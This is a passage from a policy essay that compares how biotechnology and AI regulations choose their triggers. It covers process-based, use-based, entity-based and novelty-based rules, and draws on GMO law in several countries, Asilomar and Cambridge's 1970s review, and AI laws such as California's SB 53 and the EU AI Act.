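In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He objects to regulating AI by its effects in one field at a time, which he calls product regulation. His term is broader than "product-based rule" as defined here, and includes many use-based rules. He wants policy to address the inputs to AI instead, such as who controls data, compute and models, and he names entity-based regulation as one promising approach.

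Leicht mainly objects that product regulation handles trade-offs badly. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children can also make it useful to a criminal. A group worried about scams will ask for one restriction and a union worried about jobs will ask for another, and nobody involved has much reason to defend the benefits that both restrictions would reduce. He also thinks autonomous agents will make it harder to blame either the user or the developer for a particular outcome, since neither may have been able to predict it.

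Leicht is right that developers often can't separate useful abilities from dangerous ones, but he goes too far in claiming that product regulation offers no framework for trade-offs. Drug regulators approve cancer treatments with severe side effects because the benefits to patients are greater. This is harder for a model whose benefits and harms fall on different people, but an entity-based regulator would face the same difficulty when deciding what a company's risk plan had to contain.

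Leicht's other example is smartphones. If phones and social media have harmed teenagers' mental health, as some researchers believe, the harm came from many products spreading together. A review of the first iPhone would have missed it, and a rule triggered by Apple's research budget probably would have too. Somebody would have had to study teenagers over several years and then persuade lawmakers to act.

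Input-based policy would also fail to prevent some scams, crimes and job losses. Leicht accepts these harms in exchange for a very useful technology. The harms would be smaller if governments kept enforcing ordinary laws on fraud and discrimination, which Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose to replace.

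## What the cases share, and which lessons of biotechnology hold for AI

The table compares the three biotechnology regimes with the five AI laws, orders and proposals. The declared trigger is what lawmakers or officials say a rule depends on. It often differs from what brings a plant, model or company under the rule.

| Case | Declared trigger | Trigger in practice | When someone can check it | What it wrongly catches | What it misses | How it can change |
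|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plant rules (USDA) | Risk of the product | Use of plant-pest DNA | From the design onwards | Low-risk crops made with *Agrobacterium* | Weedkiller-tolerant grass made without pest DNA | New agency rule, which a court can strike down |
| EU GMO law | Technique | Technique, plus limits on DNA changes and intended traits from 2028 | Before field trials, if the developer is honest | Harmless plants with one edit too many | Herbicide-tolerant crops from random mutagenesis | New law, though the Commission can amend the limits |
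| Canada and Argentina | Novelty, of traits in Canada and of DNA in Argentina | The same, plus foreign DNA in Canada and use of biotechnology in Argentina | Once the trait is known in Canada, from the design in Argentina | Novel but harmless foods, familiar traits added with a new gene | Familiar traits that spread widely, risky deletions in Argentina | Guidance in Canada, ministry resolution in Argentina |
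| California's SB 53 | Being at the frontier | 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Before training | Large models that have fallen behind | Distilled models, small models that work longer | New statute |
| EU AI Act | Intended use of systems, capability of models | List of uses, and 10^25 FLOP unless someone shows otherwise | Before sale for systems, before training for models | Weak models just above the line | Strong models below it, agents with no set purpose | Commission act for the threshold |
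| Executive Order 14409 | Cyberattack capability | Secret tests, for developers who take part | Once there is a model to test | Unknown, because the criteria are secret | Dangerous biology, developers who decline | Decision by officials, or a new order |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Use in important decisions | Material influence on a listed kind of decision | At deployment | Simple programs that already treat people fairly | Harms off the list or before deployment | New statute |
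| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | The company | $1 billion a year of research on general-purpose models | At any time, from accounts and budgets | Big spenders far behind the leaders | Small firms that distil strong models | New statute |

Colorado's law comes closest to having a single trigger. Nearly all the others mix two or more, for various reasons. The USDA looked for plant pests because its authority covered them. European lawmakers cared about what AI models could do, but needed a number that developers could calculate in advance. Canada added foreign DNA to its test partly because breeders wanted to know sooner which plants needed a review. In each case officials started with the property they cared about and ended up with one they had the power or the means to check, so a law's declared trigger is a poor guide to how the law works.

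The two fields have also been moving in opposite directions. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* describes recent European and American changes as a broad retreat from process-based regulation. That is roughly right, although the EU's new criteria apply only to plants made with certain techniques and the USDA has not yet decided whether to drop its special rules. AI lawmakers began by regulating uses, in the European proposal of 2021, and later added thresholds for training compute.

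### Why triggers are slow to change

The EU's definition of a GMO dates from 1990, and lawmakers did not exempt any edited plants from most of its consequences until 2026. In the final episode of the podcast series by Sullivan and colleagues, Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, reports that experts from several regulated industries also found that early choices about how to govern risk had real effects and were sometimes hard to reverse.

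Giving an agency the power to revise a trigger doesn't solve this by itself. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold but hasn't. APHIS could rewrite its plant rules, but took 33 years to do so and then lost in court. Argentina has moved faster, issuing at least three versions of its procedure since 2015, all as ministry resolutions. But rules that officials can change easily are also easy to abolish, as President Trump showed when he rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office.

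An expiry date might be a reasonable compromise. If a compute threshold lapsed after, say, four years, its supporters would have to show that it still identified the right models. But a divided legislature might let a useful rule lapse.

Argentina's early consultation also looks easy to copy. An AI developer could submit its plan for a training run, get a provisional answer about which rules apply, and confirm the details when the run ends. This would work well for a compute threshold, since the plan largely determines how much compute the run will use. For a capability threshold, the regulator could only forecast whether the model would cross it.

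### Regulating the things that use a technology

Charo summarises the American approach to biotechnology in the conversation with Sullivan and colleagues: "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing." A gene therapy goes through the process for medicines, and a crop goes to the agencies that protect food and the environment. Kluttz says Microsoft's internal oversight of AI works in a very similar way. Product teams must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological harm, or affect human rights. Kluttz's office then writes requirements for that use.

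Charo's summary oversimplifies what triggers regulation in the United States. The FDA treats altered DNA in an animal as a drug because of how it got there, and the USDA's rules apply only to engineered plants. Charo also mentions that university researchers who want to use recombinant DNA must first go to an institutional biosafety committee, which looks for dangers they may have missed. That rule depends on the technique and applies before there is a product.

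Dividing oversight by application can also leave gaps. Charo's example is a mosquito edited so it can't transmit dengue fever. The FDA reasoned that the altered DNA was a veterinary drug, but the purpose was public health and the animal was a pest, so agencies needed time to work out which of them was responsible. An AI agent that handles a company's email, hiring and payments could cause the same confusion.

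Kluttz accepts that the comparison is "not a one-to-one analogy", because AI has general models and platforms as well as applications. This difference matters more than Kluttz suggests. A scientist who uses genome editing has to know which gene to change, but a language model can supply some of the knowledge as well as carry out the work, so its danger depends less on the user's skill. Microsoft controls access as well as use, offering some of its higher-risk AI services only through a "Limited Access" programme, since customers can build almost anything on them.

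Craig Deckard takes a more balanced view, that AI needs both testing in each setting and some testing of the technology itself, as is done in genome editing and nanotechnology. Deckard also describes a weakness in relying on checks after a product is on sale. Drug companies don't always do the tests that regulators require at that stage, partly because the regulators have few resources for enforcement. Colorado may have the same problem, since it budgeted for less than half an employee to enforce its law.

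In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) also recommend regulating uses and cite European GMO law as a warning. They say seed producers responded to the rules on recombinant DNA by turning to random mutagenesis, which can produce similar crops with comparable or greater risks. They borrow the phrase "perverse innovations" for products that comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

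The American bluegrass that avoided review is a better example of an innovation than random mutagenesis, which breeders had used for decades before the EU exempted it. Distillation and longer inference are close parallels in AI, because they can keep a strong model below a compute threshold. But developers mostly use these methods to save money, so thresholds would miss some strong models even if nobody tried to evade the law.

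Wang and colleagues also worry that compute thresholds could cover harmless climate models. California and the EU have mostly avoided that mistake by covering only general-purpose models. And the paper doesn't reject technical triggers altogether. It would allow them under three conditions:

- a rule on uses or consequences would be impractical
- the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology
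- the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs

A compute threshold for models that screen job applicants would fail the first condition, because a regulator can inspect employers. A threshold aimed at biological weapons has a good chance of meeting all three. The lesson from GMO law applies to most everyday uses of AI, but much less to the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address.

The paper takes a second lesson from biology. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has to turn an idea into a genetic sequence and then a living organism, then grow, test and spread it. Governments can intervene at several steps, for example by screening orders for biological materials or licensing researchers. Wang and colleagues advise regulators to check which of these safeguards depend on the work being difficult. If AI removes the need for years of training, a screening system designed for a few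 expert buyers may no longer be enough. This advice is useful whatever trigger a government chooses for regulating AI, because better screening also protects against models that no law covers.

### Grotto's warning about public trust

Andrew Grotto's paper *Genetically Modified Organisms*, subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens with a description of GMOs that doesn't name them and could easily be read as a description of AI. The technology promises longer lives and less poverty, and much of the investment comes from American companies. Most scientists and policymakers think its products are safe, though some commentators fear a planet-wide catastrophe. The parallel is a warning that expert confidence doesn't guarantee public acceptance.

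Europe provides good evidence for that warning. From 1998 to 2004 the EU authorised no new GM crops, even though it had a law for authorising them. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without justification. The ruling did little to increase European demand for GM food.

In a case study of GM food, Sentience Institute found that unrelated safety incidents can turn people against a technology. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of saying that beef was safe. The first GM soybeans reached Europe later that year. Medical biotechnology has had consistently more support than GM food, perhaps because patients can see what they gain. If AI follows the same pattern, people may accept a tool that finds tumours and distrust one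 that scores job applicants, even if both use the same model.

This gives weak support to use-based rules, since people seem to judge a technology partly by its uses. It gives little support to process-based rules, because Europe had a strict process-based law before the dispute and it didn't prevent the loss of trust. The law may have made people more suspicious by treating one technique as a special danger for 36 years. Verfassungsblog (2026) observes that European consumers will have to adjust their perception of the risk as the rules change. Sentience Institute reports that people in places with mandatory labels are more critical of GM food, though places where people were already critical are also more likely to require labels.

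The American security think tank CNAS (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the history of biotechnology. It thinks regulation should mainly ensure safety, and that it loses credibility when governments use it for other purposes. That is a good reason not to require a safety review just to reassure people, but a weaker reason not to let the public see how officials make safety decisions.

In *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025), edited by Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser argue that the scientists' meeting at Asilomar was only a small part of how Americans came to govern recombinant DNA. They describe how Cambridge, Massachusetts, involved the public. When the NIH released its guidelines in 1976, the mayor called a public hearing, and the city set up a review board under threat of a complete ban on the research.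 The board held open meetings twice a week that autumn, where Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to people without scientific training and debated opponents. In February 1977 the city council unanimously adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, with a local biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections.

Cambridge then became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the review with building trust and giving researchers clear rules. Its two famous universities would probably have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, so it's hard to know how much the review helped. But the case shows that a process-based rule, with public scrutiny and inspections, needn't drive an industry away. The tests under Executive Order 14409 are secret, so the public can't scrutinise them in the same way.

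### Australia's gene law as a model for AI

In *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, Yusoff argues that AI lawmakers should copy Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, a process-based biotechnology law. The act prohibits any dealing with a GMO, including making or possessing one, unless the dealing falls into a permitted category. Some basic laboratory work is exempt if it meets set conditions, low-risk work needs only notification, and riskier work needs a licence from an independent regulator. Yusoff, who writes mainly about AI in health care, likes that the act applies during research, before companies have a product to defend. Yusoff says the EU AI Act is triggered by products and leaves too much of the risk assessment to developers.

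That is a fair account of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems but not of its rules on models, where a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Australian figures are more helpful, because a broad trigger is easier to tolerate when most of the work it covers is lightly regulated. Since 2001 the Australian regulator has assessed 944 applications in its two main licensing streams. Over the same period there were almost 15,000 notifications of low-risk work, about 16 for each application. Some 231 institutional committees do much of the daily oversight. In 2011 Australia also moved many clinical trials of genetically modified cell therapies from licensing to committee review, a change that experts credit with attracting trials to the country.

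Yusoff admits that the same approach would probably slow AI innovation and might be hard to scale. Gene technology needs a laboratory, but a student can adjust a small AI model on a laptop. A law that prohibited all such work by default would need an enormous exemption, and the wording of that exemption would in practice decide which work was regulated. The Australian approach would make more sense for a few dozen companies training very large models. Even then, lawmakers might want the regulator to consider economic benefits. The Australian regulator doesn't do this for GMOs at any stage of its risk analysis, and Leicht worries about the same sort of omission in AI regulation.

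### Whether to use the analogy at all

Some people distrust such comparisons in general. An essay from AEI, a free-market think tank, draws on attribute substitution, the psychological term for answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. It says policymakers did this when they regulated broadband as if it were the old telephone monopoly, and so deterred investment in rival networks. The lesson also depends on which comparison is chosen. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* looked mainly at the internet, consumer products and energy, and drew a lesson about early action and transparency.

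People can also simplify the history to fit a conclusion. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) says that early rules on biotechnology were "targeted rather than blanket" and let the industry flourish. Yet the NIH guidelines of 1976 covered recombinant DNA work in general and set stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Scientists' descriptions of a technique can also influence how it is regulated. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* notes that some people saw genome editing as a continuation of ordinary breeding, while others saw a new technology that raised new questions about whose interests it served.

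These are good reasons not to treat AI models as a kind of crop. But they apply more to some lessons than to others, so it is better to check the similarities one at a time.

### How well the process predicts danger

Miller and other critics of GMO law say that regulators can learn very little about how dangerous a plant is from the technique used to make it. Training compute is a better guide to what an AI model can do, though the relationship is loose.

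Using a criterion such as training compute or genetic technique to choose which products to review finds more harmful ones than choosing at random only if the criterion is correlated with harm. As an invented example, suppose developers release 100 models in a year, of which 9 are dangerous, and ten of the 100 exceed a compute threshold, including 6 of the dangerous ones. A regulator who tests only those ten will find 6 dangerous models, while testing ten at random would find 0.9 on average. Now suppose that 9 of 100 new plants are harmful, that ten of the 100 are transgenic, and that technique has no connection with harm. Reviewing the ten transgenic plants would find 0.9 harmful ones on average, the same as reviewing ten at random.

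The compute threshold in this example still misses 3 dangerous models, and specialised models make the problem worse. According to Hyperdimensional's *Science, Standards, Laws*, the Arc Institute trained Evo, a model that can generate whole bacterial genomes, with 2 × 10^22 operations. That was a fifth of the threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order.

Another difference favours compute thresholds. For plants, the argument from novelty weakens as people gain experience with a technique. In AI, each year's largest training run may produce abilities that nobody has seen, so the argument continues to apply, but only for a threshold that rises with the leading models. A threshold that stays at 10^26 will eventually cover familiar models, much as the American plant rules came to cover familiar maize.

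The usual scientific objection to process-based rules for plants is fairly weak when applied to compute thresholds for general-purpose models, as long as the threshold is only a first filter. The objection is much stronger if crossing the threshold brings heavy duties that stay in place whatever later tests find.

### Reading a plant and testing a model

A laboratory can sequence a plant's DNA and compare it with that of a known variety. This doesn't reveal all the plant's traits, so breeders still need field trials, but the traits are fairly stable. An AI model that was safe when tested can become dangerous later if somebody writes better software to use with it.

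Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights in the same way, and test results can change with better tools or further training. This is a strong reason not to base a law on a single capability test at release. It also moderately supports triggers based on training compute or on the company, because they still apply when a model's abilities change. Capability tests would still be useful for deciding what a developer has to do.

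Plants also have the advantage of a good standard of comparison. In the conversation with Sullivan and colleagues, Charo says that American regulators let foods much like existing ones go on sale without prior approval, but require a long review before a truly novel product can be sold. Canada's test of substantial equivalence works similarly. People have eaten ordinary potatoes for centuries, so showing that a new potato is similar to them is good evidence that it's safe.

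An AI regulator could likewise ask whether a new model helps attackers more than the models already available. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it showed that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The lesson about novelty is therefore useful for AI, but it is less reliable than it is for food because the standard of comparison would keep moving. If each new model could raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one without a review, ten models could raise it to about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10). To prevent this, a regulator would need to compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as with their latest competitors.

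### Proving how something was made

In both fields, the finished product may not show how it was made, as the European GMO laboratories found with edited plants. Records are also incomplete. According to a market review published by the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, companies don't have to give precise information about which edited plants farmers are growing, and many countries don't require a declaration for the seeds or the food.

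A published AI model has the same problem. Anyone can count its parameters, but no one can tell from the weights how many tokens it was trained on. By the usual formula, a model with 400 billion parameters is below California's threshold if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens and above it if it was trained on 50 trillion. A high test score wouldn't prove that the model was above the threshold, because the developer might have distilled it from a stronger model.

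However, the process is much easier to observe in AI than in biotechnology. Charo expects genome editing to reach junior high school biology classes, whereas a training run of 10^26 operations needs a data centre, a lot of electricity and often a cloud company that keeps accounts. European inspectors have no comparable evidence when they want to check how someone bred a foreign plant.

This is a moderately strong argument that a process-based rule is easier to enforce for large AI models than for edited plants, provided the law requires developers to keep records and report their compute. The argument is weaker for smaller training runs. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 operations would need only a fiftieth of the chip time, which a company could more easily hide among its other work. The argument also does little to show that the rule could be enforced against foreign developers, whose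 data centres American and European officials can't inspect.

### Harm before release

Some laboratory organisms could infect a researcher or escape long before anyone applies to sell them. The NIH guidelines therefore covered experiments, and institutional biosafety committees still review such work in advance. The United States has kept this process-based trigger for laboratory research while saying that its policy for products doesn't depend on technique. These positions are consistent because a committee can review only the planned experiment when scientists haven't made the organism yet.

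AI developers face the same problem. Theft can happen during training and break-ins can happen during tests, before a law triggered by deployment would apply. This is the strongest argument for a process-based or entity-based trigger, and biotechnology supports it well. An entity-based rule would cover more than a process-based one because it would also apply to the company's testing of smaller models, which may be just as careless.

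The duties could also follow the biological example, with stricter isolation for models that might be more dangerous. But they would be harder to enforce, because no government agency controls AI developers' funding as the NIH controlled many biologists' grants. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out that academic scientists led the work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, whereas competing private companies now build most AI. The academics had mixed motives, since many hoped that restraining themselves would prevent Congress from passing stricter rules, but they did pause their riskiest experiments in 1974. AI companies carried on after more than 30,000 people signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. A government that wants AI laboratories to contain dangerous research will probably have to require it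 by law.
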